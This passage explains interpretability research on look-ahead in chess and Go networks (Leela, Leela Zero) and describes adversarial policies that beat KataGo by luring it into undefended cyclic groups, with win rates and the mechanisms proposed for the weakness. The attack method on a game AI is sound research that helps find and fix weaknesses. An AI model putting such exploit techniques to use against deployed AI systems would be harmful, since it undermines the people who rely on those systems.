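The first condition removes puzzles that simple heuristics can solve. The second is needed because the researchers had to know which line of play to look for. If Leela had chosen a wrong move, it might have been analyzing any of many wrong lines.

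The filter left about 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5%. In 83% of them, the first two moves went to the same square, compared with 47% before filtering. (Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as a separate move, so the knight move, the pawn's capture and the rook move are the first, second and third.) The squares often match because the player sacrifices a piece and the opponent captures it where it landed. The filter wasn't designed to select sacrifices, but the small network probably does especially badly on them, so the filter removed a smaller share of them than of other puzzles. The 83% is only a rough measure of how common sacrifices are, because the first two moves of an ordinary exchange also share a square.

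The filter makes look-ahead more likely but doesn't establish it. Leela has about 280 times as many parameters as the small network, so it could hold many more heuristics, including ones for unusual sacrifices. Establishing look-ahead requires experiments on the network itself.

### Patching the square of the third move

Leela's network is a 15-layer transformer with one token position for each of the board's 64 squares. At the end, it scores each move from only two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store information about later moves on the squares involved. In the example, information about the rook move would then be on h4.

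They tested this with activation patching, one square and one layer at a time. To find the second position for each puzzle, a program generated a few hundred candidates by adding or removing a pawn or moving another piece. It kept those in which Leela's probability for the original best move fell below 10% while the small network's output hardly changed. In the example, the change was on h6.

The researchers measured the effect in log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that Leela gives the correct first move. In the early layers, patching the changed square had the largest effect, as expected, since the two inputs differ there. In the late layers, the first move's destination square had the largest effect, because it directly determines that move's score. In the layers between, the square of the third move became important. Patching it in layer 10 reduced the log odds by 1.88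 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%.

For comparison, the researchers took the largest effect among the other 61 squares in each puzzle. These effects averaged 0.55, which would lower 50% to about 37%. The first move therefore depends heavily on what the network stores on a square that matters only two half-moves later.

The squares of the second move did not stand out in the same way, even in puzzles where the second move went to a different square from the first. Jenner and colleagues were unsure why. One possibility is that the opponent's reply is usually obvious in these puzzles. Another is that deleting the opponent's best reply does not make the first move any worse, so there is no reason for the network's probability for that move to fall.

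### Attention heads and the third move

Information stored on h4 can only affect the knight move if it reaches g6, where the knight lands. Leela is a transformer, and its attention heads carry information from square to square. Each head has one attention weight for each of the 64 × 64 = 4,096 ordered pairs of squares.

When Jenner and colleagues patched Leela's 360 attention heads one at a time, L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12) had by far the largest average effect. In 29.8% of the puzzles, its largest attention weight carried information from the third-move square to the first-move square. They describe this as moving information "backward in time", although it happens within a single forward pass.

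They then set only that weight to zero. In more than 10% of the puzzles, this reduced the log odds of the correct move by over 1.5, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18%. That is a striking effect for changing one of about 1.5 million attention weights, though the reduction was smaller in most of the puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

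The result also depends on the kind of puzzle. When the first two moves went to different squares, nearly all the effects in the study were weaker, and the comparison for L12H12 was reversed, with the single weight mattering less than the other 4,095 together. The head may therefore specialize in lines where the opponent captures the piece that has just moved. Such lines make up most of the puzzle set, so the overall averages mainly reflect them.

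Another experiment used heads that each follow the movement of one type of piece. Jenner and colleagues identified 22 heads whose weights connect squares a knight's move apart, 27 that do the same for bishops and 29 for rooks. They expected the network to use these heads to work out what a piece could do after its next move, such as what a rook on h4 would attack in the example.

To test this, they took puzzles with more than three moves. In the heads for the piece making the third move, they blocked information flowing out of the square that piece moves to. They left only the connection back to the square it came from, so the network could still represent the move itself. In 60% of these puzzles, the log odds of the correct first move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking information from a random square, had little effect.

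This is the hardest result to explain with heuristics alone, because the network relies on the moves that the piece could make from the third-move square, even though the piece is not yet there when Leela chooses its move. A heuristic that takes those moves into account already performs part of look-ahead. The importance of h4 does not rule out a detector for a familiar mating pattern, since such a detector might well use information on that square.

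### Predicting the third move with a probe

Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe to find the square of the third move from Leela's activations and the square of the first move. They modelled the probe on the way L12H12 computes its weights. Its accuracy peaked at 92% after layer 12, compared with 15% on a copy of Leela with random parameters.

The probe's 92% accuracy was measured only on puzzles that Leela solves, most of which have one clearly best line. In a quiet position, the best third move often depends on the opponent's reply, so no probe could predict it as well. The figure therefore doesn't measure how accurately Leela predicts its own moves in ordinary games.

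### One line of play in selected positions

The experiments support the claim that Leela looks ahead but do not show that it searches, because Jenner and colleagues looked for a single line of moves in each puzzle and did not test whether the network compares that line with others. They also could not describe exactly how Leela looks ahead.

The selection of puzzles also limits the conclusion. The filter favoured positions where look-ahead was likely, so the results do not show how often Leela looks ahead in a normal game. Leela also solved every puzzle in the set, so the results do not show what its look-ahead does when it gets the answer wrong. An early version of Jenner and colleagues' paper aptly called the findings an "existence proof". Jenner and colleagues also note that chess may favour look-ahead more than other tasks.

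### How far ahead the network represents moves

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended the experiments on the same network to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's third and fourth. Patching the fifth-move square affected the choice of first move in most types of puzzle. Patching the seventh-move square had only a small effect, and a probe for it did only slightly better on Leela than on a random network. Cruz concludes that the seventh move is near the limit of the network's look-ahead.

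The effect also depended on the type of line, even among lines of the same length. In each row of the table, the opponent starts by capturing the piece that just moved, as in the g6 puzzle.

| Moves three to five | Effect of patching the fifth-move square |
|---|---|
| The opponent captures the piece that has just moved again | Strong |
| All three moves go to different squares | Moderate |
| The player captures the piece that the opponent has just moved | Weak |

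An older fixed-depth search would reach the fifth move in all three cases or in none. Leela therefore does not look ahead to a single fixed depth, and a test that uses only one type of trap could overstate or understate how far it usually looks. Patching may also miss some of the look-ahead, because the network might not need to store much about the fifth move in advance if that move is an obvious recapture.

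L12H12 again carried information back to the first move, this time from the fifth move and, in some longer puzzles, from the seventh. It responded to similar arrangements of squares whether they occurred early or late in the line. It was also more important in lines that ended in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, mattered more in other lines. We would expect a network that follows a line of play to reuse one mechanism at several depths. But Cruz also describes the mechanism as general pattern matching and says that we cannot tell from the experiments whether the network is truly planning.

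Networks can also choose correctly when the reason for a move is too distant to calculate. In an example from *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), a newer Leela network found the only move that draws and correctly judged the position as a draw. The position was a fortress, which the weaker side can hold indefinitely because the opponent cannot break in. A search of a few half-moves cannot confirm that a fortress will hold for the rest of the game, so the network probably recognized its structure. The distance between a move and its benefit is therefore a poor measure of how far a network looks ahead.

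### Evidence for more than one line

Cruz also investigated whether Leela considers several lines, a question Jenner and colleagues had left open. This required puzzles in which the network was undecided between two first moves and each led to a clear continuation. The two lines also had to use different squares so that Cruz could separate their effects. Only 609 of about 4 million Lichess puzzles met all these conditions.

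Patching the square of either line's third move often made the network more likely to choose the other line's first move. L12H12 carried information back along each line separately. Leela therefore seems to follow both lines at once, much as the Sokoban network extends several routes in parallel.

Whether this counts as search depends on what one means by comparing lines. The probabilities of all the legal moves must add up to 100%, so anything that makes B look worse makes A more likely. The network could therefore evaluate each line independently and compare them only when it converts its scores into probabilities. That would still be a simple form of search, because the outcome of each line affects which move the network plays, but not the kind in which the result for one line determines which line to examine next. There is also less evidence for this than for a single line, with between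 36 and 111 puzzles in each of the four groups that Cruz reports.

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a similar parallel structure in BT4, a newer and stronger Leela network. They broke the network's computation into simpler units, called features, and traced which features affected the probability of each candidate move. The pathways for different candidates ran largely in parallel, and information about each move gradually collected on the squares where the move starts and ends.

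Their main example is a position where White's queen can capture a pawn on h7 with immediate checkmate. BT4 gave this move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture that merely gives check. According to Lin and colleagues, the network correctly accounted for White's bishop on d3, which helps with the mate, and a black rook on f7, which defends, but gave too much weight to defensive considerations involving a pawn on g2.

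A program that tries every legal move finds this mate by searching one half-move ahead, so the distance of the decisive event cannot explain the error. A network can thus represent a move several turns away in one position and undervalue an immediate mate in another. The researchers picked this single position for close study, so it doesn't show how often BT4 makes such errors.

### Unusual positions

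If a network works out the consequences of its moves, it should still do so when the board looks unfamiliar. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) tested this with a 270-million-parameter network trained to copy Stockfish's best move. They removed from the training data every position where a player had more pieces of one type than at the start of the game, such as three white queens, and every position where a player had two bishops on squares of the same colour. Such positions are legal but rare because they require pawn promotion.

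The network completely solved 58.8% of 1,000 ordinary puzzles and 54.7% of 1,000 puzzles with these unusual sets of pieces, so it did almost as well on positions of a kind it had never seen. This is evidence against simple memorization, but not against heuristics in general. A third queen in one corner doesn't change most of the patterns elsewhere on the board, so a network that had learned local patterns could also solve many of these puzzles.

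Mészáros and colleagues also tested more extreme positions, in which White had 2 to 4 rooks and 3 to 15 knights against a lone king. The network still made a legal move 90.2% of the time, but it picked Stockfish's first choice in only 2% of the positions and one of Stockfish's top ten in 13.8%. White probably has many winning moves with so many pieces, so these figures may make the network's play look worse than it was. Even so, the gap between legal moves and good ones is very large. The network had learned how the pieces move on almost any board, but its ability to choose good moves depended much more on familiar positions.

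Full games gave a similar result. In ordinary chess, the network ranked between levels 2 and 3 of Stockfish, whose levels run from 0 to 20. In Chess960, where the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order, it fell to between levels 0 and 1. Stockfish searches the same way in both versions, so the shuffled start weakens it only slightly. Against opponents on Lichess, many of whom also rely on familiar openings, the network's rating was about the same in both versions.

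These tests measured only behaviour, and they used a different network from Leela. That network's Lichess rating is about 1550, far below the 2600 of Leela's policy network, so Leela may not share its weaknesses. Repeating the patching experiments on puzzles with unusual sets of pieces would show whether Leela still relies on the square of its third move in positions unlike those in its training games.

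## Ladders in Go: a long calculation that a pattern can replace

The chess experiments found look-ahead over a few moves. In Go, a trap called the ladder can take more than sixty moves to play out, but it is one of the first things beginners learn.

### Stones, liberties and eyes

In Go, Black and White take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 × 19. Stones never move, but a player can capture them. Stones of one colour connected along the grid lines form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A group with one liberty left is in atari. If the opponent fills that liberty, the whole group comes off the board. The game ends when both players pass in a row. Under Chinese rules, each player scores one point for every intersection they occupy or surround.

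An eye is an empty point that a group surrounds. In the corner below, X is Black, O is White, and Black's group has eyes at a1 and c1.

```
3  O O O O O
2  X X X X O
1  . X . X O
   a b c d e
```

White has filled every outside liberty but cannot capture the group. A white stone at a1 would have no liberties and would capture nothing, because Black still has a liberty at c1. A stone at c1 would fail for the same reason, and White cannot fill both points at once. If a1 were Black's only eye, a white stone there would fill the last liberty and capture the whole group. A group with two eyes is therefore safe even when completely surrounded.

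### A ladder, move by move

On the small board below, White plays c2 and puts the black stone at b2 in atari.

```
7  . . . . . . .
6  . . . . . . .
5  . . . . . . .
4  . . . . . . .
3  O . . . . . .
2  O X . . . . .
1  . O . . . . .
   a b c d e f g
```

Black can run to b3, which raises the group's liberties from one to two. White takes one with b4, putting the group in atari again. Black runs to c3, White plays d3, Black runs to c4, White plays c5, and so on up the board. White has to play each atari from the correct side. After Black c3, for example, White c4 would let Black run to d3 and gain a third liberty.

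When Black reaches f7, the position looks like this:

```
7  . . . . O X .
6  . . . O X X O
5  . . O X X O .
4  . O X X O . .
3  O X X O . . .
2  O X O . . . .
1  . O . . . . .
   a b c d e f g
```

Black's only liberty is g7. White plays there and captures ten stones, when Black could have given up only one. Running is a trap because each escape briefly gains a liberty but adds a stone to the loss. On a full-size board, the same ladder would last 67 moves and Black would lose 34 stones.

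Now suppose Black already had a stone at f6. The ladder starts in the same way, but when Black runs to e6, the group connects to f6 and has three liberties. White can no longer put it in atari with one move, and White's stones are now weak. A black stone at f4, for instance, would put e4 and f5 in atari together. The stone at f6 is called a ladder breaker, and White falls into a trap by starting the ladder when one is on the board.

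### Why ladders looked like a test of look-ahead

The stones around b2 are the same whether or not the ladder works, so a heuristic that judges only the local position cannot give the right answer in both cases. Almost every move is forced, so a player only has to follow one line to the end. A ladder therefore seems to test look-ahead without requiring a player to compare many lines, and it seems too long for simple rules to solve.

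Early AlphaZero-style programs did badly on this test. *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) describes Facebook's reimplementation of AlphaZero. A prototype won all 20 games against four of the world's top 30 professionals, but sudden drops in its estimated chance of winning revealed weaknesses such as misreading ladders.

They took the decisive positions from 100 games with ladders and tested the program on them throughout training. Its ladder play improved while the size of the training adjustments stayed fixed, got worse each time they reduced that size, and then recovered. It was still making mistakes late in training. Raising the search from 1,600 to 6,400 visits per move generally helped but did not eliminate the mistakes. The positions came from a set of difficult ladders, so the results do not measure how often the program misread ordinary ones. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death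 Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still uses these ladder mistakes as an example of how such programs can fail.

Four times the search might make only a modest difference, because the depth of the search depends less on the number of visits than on how strongly the network favours the ladder moves. Suppose each position in the ladder passes 80% of its visits on to the next ladder move. After n moves, 1,600 × 0.8ⁿ visits remain, which falls below one after about 33 moves. Starting with 6,400 visits, this takes about 39 moves. If each position passed on 95%, 1,600 visits would reach well over 100 moves, enough for any ladder.

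Tian and colleagues suspected that their network's design was poorly suited to ladders and that the network memorised particular situations instead. The Economist's *The latest AI can work things out without being taught* attributed AlphaGo Zero's similar difficulty to its inability to extrapolate the repeating pattern as human novices do.

### The same move with and without a breaker

The ELF OpenGo test combined a network with search. *How LZ reads out ladders*, by a Go player who posts as xela, reports results for the network and the search separately for Leela Zero, an open-source copy of AlphaGo Zero. The test used seven networks from different stages of the project and two positions, with 2,000 visits per position. In one position, White has a working ladder and must start it. In the other, black stones in the far corner break the ladder, so the same move is a mistake.

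| Network | Blocks | Policy, ladder works | Policy, ladder broken | Visits to the mistake | Starts broken ladder? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 5 | 28% | 29% | 239 | No |
| 57 | 5 | 54% | 57% | 494 | No |
| 91 | 6 | 53% | 54% | 494 | No |
| 116 | 10 | 50% | 47% | 1,852 | Yes |
| 157 | 15 | 88% | 93% | 1,983 | Yes |
| 173 | 20 | 78% | 82% | 1,943 | Yes |
| 258 | 40 | 97% | 3% | 4 | No |

(A block is a pair of layers, and "policy" is the probability that the network gives to starting the ladder before any search.)

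The first six policy networks gave the move about the same probability in both positions, so they did not distinguish a working ladder from a broken one. Networks 57 and 91 avoided starting the broken ladder because the search followed it to its end. Network 57 needed just over 500 visits to change its move. Network 45 also avoided the broken ladder, but this is weak evidence that its search followed the ladder, since it did not start the working one either, even with a million visits.

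The middle three networks were stronger players than the small ones, yet they fell into the trap. Network 116's search followed the broken ladder partway, but the network then estimated White's chance of winning at 79%, and the search moved on before reaching the breaker. Better heuristics had made the search more selective, but they were not yet good enough to recognise a broken ladder. The external search did the planning, so a tester who saw only the final moves might wrongly conclude that the small networks planned and the larger ones did not.

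Network 258 got both positions right with almost no reading. But the positions differed in who held the far corner, so the network might have learned only that a ladder towards Black's corner is good for Black. Another forum member suggested moving the breaker one point at a time to see whether the network's judgement changed where it should.

A third member, ez4u, found a failure in a slightly later network. After White started the working ladder, ez4u placed a distant black stone in its path, which broke the ladder. White should then have dealt with the ladder, but the network favored a move near the new stone. In 1.3 million visits after that move, the search tried Black's escape only three times. The search could read the ladder, but the network had directed it to other moves. When ez4u played the escape on the board, White's estimated chance of winning fell within 2,000 visits.

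KataGo, now a leading open-source Go program, handled ez4u's position in 252 visits. This is not evidence that its network has learned to look ahead in ladders, because the network receives the answer as an input. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, lists one input that marks moves that catch the opponent in a ladder, and three that mark stones a ladder could capture now, one turn ago or two turns ago. A separate program computes these inputs before the network runs. KataGo can still misjudge large groups for other reasons.

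### Replacing the calculation with a diagonal scan

After every four moves, a ladder returns to the same shape one point further up and one point further across. As long as the path is clear, a player knows the result of the next four moves without playing them out, and the ladder's outcome depends on what it runs into.

In the example, the two players' stones occupy four neighbouring diagonals. A black stone on either diagonal just outside them can also break the ladder, by taking a liberty from White's wall. A player can therefore scan six diagonals from the start of the ladder to find the nearest stone. The ladder usually fails if that stone is black, and usually works if it is white or if there is no stone before the edge.

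Go players know this as the rule of six. In *Deep learning and ladder blindness*, a forum discussion started by MikeKyle, one contributor claimed that people use the rule for most ladders, and another replied that he did not. A third, moha, pointed out that a network could learn a similar rule by comparing the nearest stones on neighbouring diagonals. The rule can fail when several stones lie close together, but a few exceptions would not stop training from reinforcing it.

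Networks took a long time to learn this simple rule partly because information about a distant stone has to cross the board. In Leela Zero, it can travel at most two points per block, so a five-block network can barely connect the start of a ladder to a breaker 12 points away. But ten blocks are enough to cross the whole board, and the networks with 10, 15 and 20 blocks still failed. Another likely reason is that learning only part of the rule helps little. A network that detects breakers only as far as halfway along the path still gets long ladders wrong, so training offers few easy steps towards the full rule. The path-star task for language models had the same difficulty.

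Forum members had also noticed that Leela Zero tended to play as if ladders worked, and ELF OpenGo as if they did not. These are only players' impressions, but either tendency would be a heuristic that search has to correct.

### The breaker channel in Leela Zero

In 2023, Haoxing Du, then an intern at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, looked for the ladder judgement inside Leela Zero's 40-block network, without any external search. Du generated pairs of boards with the same ladder, one with a breaker and one without. Over 50 pairs, the network gave the move that continues the ladder an average probability of 39.7% without a breaker and 3.4% with one. (These are averages of the logarithms, converted back to probabilities.)

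Du then used activation patching to copy activations from the board with a breaker into a run on the board without one, and measured the share of the difference that this reproduced:

(patched − no breaker) / (breaker − no breaker)

Each term is the log probability of the ladder move. A score of 0% means the patch changed nothing, and a score of 100% means the network behaved as though the breaker were there.

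Du also used path patching to find out where the information travels. Path patching changes only what a component sends along one chosen route, rather than its effect on everything after it, as ordinary patching does. The first ten or so blocks had almost no direct effect on the output, but the first five had a large effect through later blocks. The early blocks evidently computed information that the rest of the network used.

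Channel 118 held most of that information. It is one of 256 channels in each block, which are laid out like those of the Sokoban network. Patching it in the first five blocks reproduced 79.9% of the difference, enough to lower the probability from 39.7% to about 5.6%. The next most influential channel reproduced 15.7%. In Du's example, information about the breaker needed at least four blocks to reach the ladder, and channel 118 reflected it about as soon as that was possible.

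This could still have been a very fast calculation, with each block working out several ladder moves. To check, Du moved one stone so that the ladder no longer existed. The network's move probabilities changed completely, but channel 118 stayed almost the same. The channel therefore responds to stones along the diagonal whether or not there is a ladder. Some other part of the network must recognise the ladder, and later blocks combine the two signals.

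Du's dataset includes ladders of only two starting lengths, because the network was much less accurate on ladders that had already run for more or fewer moves. Du suggests that long ladders are rare in the training data because strong players seldom play them out. If part of a ladder is already on the board, fewer moves remain, so a program that calculates them should have an easier task. The network's lower accuracy on longer ladders is therefore a sign that it learned a pattern from typical examples.

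Channel 118 handles ladders in only one of the four diagonal directions, but two other researchers found similar early channels for the other three. It is less clear how the network computes the channel, because the 154 earlier components that Du identified as helping to form it together reproduced only 31.5% of the difference. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with The Economist's claim that AlphaGo Zero could not extrapolate, since Leela Zero has nearly the same design and learned to extend a diagonal across the board.

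### Depth in moves and depth of computation

A breaker 12 points away may be almost 50 moves from affecting the ladder, but a network can carry the information to the start in six blocks, because each block covers two points, or eight moves of play. The depth of a problem in moves is therefore not the same as the depth of the computation needed to solve it. A program that works by trying moves must read the whole sequence, while a network can need far less computation if the moves repeat a pattern. A short line in which each move creates a new situation can require more computation than a long, repetitive one.

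Solving a sixty-move ladder may therefore be weaker evidence of look-ahead than solving a three-move chess combination that has no familiar pattern. The maze networks had a similar shortcut, dead-end filling, which finds a long route without following it.

Testers could alter ladders so that the scan and the calculation give different answers:

- **Move the breaker sideways, one point at a time.** Both a reader and an accurate detector should change their answer where the breaker stops working. A network that only registers who holds the far corner should not. This exposes crude heuristics but cannot distinguish a good detector from a reader.
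- **Make the breaker capturable.** Arrange the stones so that one of White's ladder moves also puts the breaker in atari and White can capture it in time. A detector would still find a black stone in the path and reject the ladder, whereas a reader would find that the ladder works.
- **Turn the ladder.** Place stones that force the ladder to change direction partway, with the decisive stone on the second diagonal. A detector that scans only the first diagonal would miss it.

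A turning ladder also helps separate the length of a plan from the distance information has to travel, which both increased with corridor length in the Sokoban experiments. They also increase together in a straight ladder, but a ladder that turns back towards its start can take many moves while its decisive stone is only a few points away. If a network needs more blocks to judge a turning ladder than a straight ladder with a breaker at the same distance, the extra computation is more likely to come from following the moves.

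## Cyclic groups: how weak players beat superhuman Go programs

In Go, a cyclic group is a large group of connected stones that forms a loop, usually around some of the opponent's stones. Such groups are rare in ordinary games, and strong Go programs often misjudge them. A player who knows this can steer games towards a cyclic group and win repeatedly in the same way.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) exposed this weakness in KataGo. They trained an adversarial policy, an agent that learns to beat one particular opponent, called the victim, by making it blunder rather than by playing well in general. Beginners can beat this agent, but it won nearly all its games against KataGo, which is stronger than any human.

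### Training against a frozen KataGo

The training resembled AlphaZero's, except that the adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of itself, and trained only on positions where it was its own turn to move. Whenever the adversary's tree search reached a position with KataGo to move, it took a move from KataGo's policy network instead of the adversary's. An attacker therefore needs to be able to run KataGo's network on any position, but does not need to see its parameters.

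The adversary started with random parameters and would have lost every game against the strongest KataGo. The researchers therefore began with an early version of KataGo and switched to later ones as the adversary's win rate rose. They then gradually increased the latest version's search to 131,072 visits per move. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

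The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. KataGo was then patched to prevent this, and a second adversary, trained against the patched version, learned to capture cyclic groups.

### How the trap closes

Wang and colleagues describe a typical game in which KataGo, playing Black, used 1,600 visits per move. The adversary, playing White, opened so poorly that KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. At move 20, the adversary began building a square of four stones in one quarter of the board. By ordinary standards these stones were dead, meaning that White could not save them from capture. At move 74, the adversary began surrounding the black stones around the square. Over more than 100 moves, it enclosed these black stones and led KataGo to join them into a loop.

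KataGo could have saved the cyclic group at any time before move 189, but it played other moves and lost the group. The team's Go expert thought someone who had played for only a few months might have found a saving move.

The trap was therefore to leave the loop undefended; building it was not the decisive mistake. Defending a safe group wastes a turn that could gain points elsewhere, but if the group is in danger, those points are worth far less than its stones.

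In games like this, KataGo typically predicts a win with over 99% confidence for most of the game, and its confidence often drops sharply only one move before its group is captured.

An early, weaker version of KataGo's network sometimes escaped a similar attack. Partway through the adversary's training, when it was attacking large groups that were only sometimes cyclic, its results against this network got worse. The expert thought the weaker network played more defensive moves when it was far ahead, whether or not they were needed, and that some of these happened to save the group. A tester who looked only at the results could have mistaken this habit for look-ahead.

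### Results against programs and people

The table shows how often the finished adversary won. It used 600 visits per move throughout.

| KataGo's search | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None (patched version) | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits (patched version) | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits. At ten million visits, a single move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. The last two rows use only 50 games each, so either figure could be off by more than ten percentage points.

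More search did not make the adversary stronger. It did best with between 128 and 600 visits, which suggests that out-calculating KataGo matters less to its success than having learned which positions KataGo misjudges.

The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it loses to novices. One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat it by 36.5 points as Black and 65.5 as White. On a public Go server, it played over 2,300 games and ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's grade. Its search still modeled these opponents as KataGo, but the researchers doubt that modeling them more accurately would have helped much.

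The attack does not depend on an exact sequence of moves. The team's Go expert studied the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program on the same server. That program was a version of KataGo run by someone else. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A professional given that advantage would almost never lose. He let the program surround a small group of his stones, then surrounded the resulting loop and made its capture certain before the program defended it. He also kept enough of the rest of the board for the capture to win him the game.

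The adversary did much worse against programs it had not trained on, winning 6.1% of 132 games against Leela Zero and 3.5% of 142 against ELF OpenGo. Its search kept predicting KataGo's moves rather than theirs, so the low win rates do not show that these programs understand cyclic groups. The human expert beat Leela Zero with the same method, and Wu, who created KataGo, found that Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and a third program, MiniGo, also badly misjudged cyclic groups in test positions. The programs may differ only in how easily an opponent can lead them into building a loop.

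### Where more search helps

Wang and colleagues tested how much search KataGo needs, using ten games that it had lost with about 1,600 visits per move. In each game, their expert found KataGo's last chance to win, and they gave KataGo more visits at that point.

| Visits | Winning move | Inconclusive move | Losing move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
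| 100,000 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 1 | 1 |

(An inconclusive move is one that only postpones the decision, such as a threat the opponent has to answer.)

These games came from an earlier version of the adversary, which had trained against opponents using at most 256 visits. As its opponents searched more, the adversary learned to set traps that took longer to close. In 25 of its wins against KataGo with ten million visits, the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after the last chance to avoid it, compared with 6.4 moves in 25 wins against KataGo with less search.

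The researchers also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move, and gave it a billion visits. It still chose a losing move in all five.

KataGo can miss a capture eight moves away, even though it can read ladders of more than sixty moves, because its search relies on the network to suggest moves. If the network treats the loop as safe, the moves that attack it look pointless. Suppose the search gives each attacking move 2% of the visits that reach the position before it. A capture eight moves away takes about four attacking moves, so ten million visits would reach it only about 1.6 times (10,000,000 × 0.02⁴), too few to affect KataGo's choice.

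### Counting liberties round a loop

Wu has proposed an explanation for why the network misjudges these groups. KataGo's network is convolutional, so most of its layers update each point on the board using only that point and its immediate neighbours. To judge a large group, the network must pass information along it step by step. A simple way to count the group's liberties is for each stone to add its own to the total it receives from one side and pass the new total to the other.

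In the two positions below, T, B and X are black stones and O is a white stone. In both positions, Black has exactly two liberties, one next to T and one next to B.

```
Complete loop          Broken loop

O O O O O O O          O O O O O O O
O X X T X X O          O O X T X X O
O X O . O X O          O X O . O X O
O X O . O X O          O X O . O X O
O X X B X X O          O X X B X X O
O O O O O O O          O O O O O O O
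```

The only difference is the stone in the top left corner of the loop, which is black on the left and white on the right. The white stones inside are still surrounded, because stones do not connect diagonally.

T's total for the group is its own liberty plus the numbers arriving from its two sides. In the broken loop, B's liberty arrives once, after seven steps, and the total stays at two. In the complete loop, B's liberty arrives from both sides at once, and seven steps later T's own liberty also comes back from both sides.

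| Steps | Total at T, broken loop | Total at T, complete loop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 2 | 3 |
| 14 | 2 | 5 |
| 21 | 2 | 7 |

The method gives the right answer for any group that branches without forming a loop, because each liberty can reach a given stone by only one route. On a loop, the total keeps growing until the network runs out of layers. A network that counts this way would treat a group in serious danger as very safe.

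To avoid the error, the network would have to pass from stone to stone which liberties it had counted, not just how many. The graph-searching transformer that Saparov and colleagues studied merges sets of nodes, which works even when several routes lead to the same node, because adding an item to a set twice changes nothing. But a set takes much more of a network's capacity than a single number.

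The network rarely needs the harder method during training. Wu estimates that fewer than 0.1% of games contain large loops whose safety is in doubt. Small loops, such as the ring of stones around a one-point eye, are extremely common, and a few layers can cover the whole shape, so he expects networks to handle them correctly. (The loop in the diagram is small only so that it fits on the page.) The adversary's results are consistent with his expectation, since it built loops and won only on boards of at least 12 × 12.

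The network could make the same error when counting eyes. Wu, writing as lightvector in *Ars Technica article about go*, compares the network's method to walking along a group in every direction and counting eyes or liberties until the group ends, which never happens on a large loop.

### Breaking the loop

If the loop causes the error, breaking it should remove the error even when everything else that matters stays the same. Wu tested this on many positions from the adversary's games. KataGo consistently misjudged a group that surrounded enemy stones and connected back to itself in a loop. It judged the group correctly when he broke the loop with a diagonal cut like the one in the diagram, which kept the enemy stones surrounded. The result was the same whether most of the group's liberties were inside or outside the loop.

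Wu's comparison was also a reply to a critic who had pointed out that KataGo solves simpler problems in which a group has inside liberties. It shows that inside liberties are not the cause. What the network does with the loop is still unknown, because a detector that treated every large ring as safe would pass the same test without counting anything.

Wang and colleagues looked for the effect inside the network by comparing pairs of positions that differed by one or two stones. The change broke the loop but left the best move and the safety of every group the same. A few channels in layer 26, out of about 40 layers, differed clearly between the two versions, and the earlier layers showed no comparable pattern. The same channels also differed between the original network and a later one that had trained on cyclic positions. When they changed a stone in a position where the loop was already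 broken, these channels showed nothing unusual.

The network therefore detects the loop, but fairly late, as one would expect if counts have to travel round a large group before they go wrong. The researchers warn that these channels may not be the root of the problem. They did not use activation patching to check whether the channels affect KataGo's evaluation, which would be a natural next test.

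### The liberty counts that KataGo already receives

A difficulty with Wu's explanation is that, as Wang and colleagues point out, a separate program already calculates liberty counts and supplies them to KataGo's network as an input. If the network needed only the literal number of liberties, it could use that input instead of calculating the number badly itself.

One answer is that what often matters is how many moves it would take to capture a group, which can be higher than its number of liberties because the attacker may first have to make preparatory moves. The network has to estimate this number itself and could still count parts of it twice.

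Miscounted eyes would explain KataGo's confidence better. If a cyclic group has one real eye and the network counts it from both directions, the group would seem to have two eyes and therefore be safe. This fits an estimate above 99%, but neither Wu nor Wang and colleagues have found such a count in the network.

Wu was more than 70% confident in the broad claim that the main causes were convolution and the shortage of examples, though that figure did not cover every detail of the counting method. In a later interview, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, he was more cautious and said that people were not entirely sure why networks make this mistake.

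In that interview he gave another example of a rule that fails on loops. Players often judge an eye by the four points diagonal to it. If the opponent controls two or more of them, the eye is usually false and won't keep the group alive. But in a cyclic group, two eyes that look false by this rule can both be real. This example does not explain the attack, because the error would make a safe group look dead, whereas the adversary wins because KataGo treats a doomed group as safe.

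### Training on cyclic positions

Adding examples should help if the main problem is a shortage of them. From December 2022, KataGo's official training started about 0.08% of its self-play games from cyclic positions selected by Wu, and the share later rose to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original adversary won only 5.9% of 2,000 games against the new network without search, and none of 400 when KataGo used 1,600 visits.

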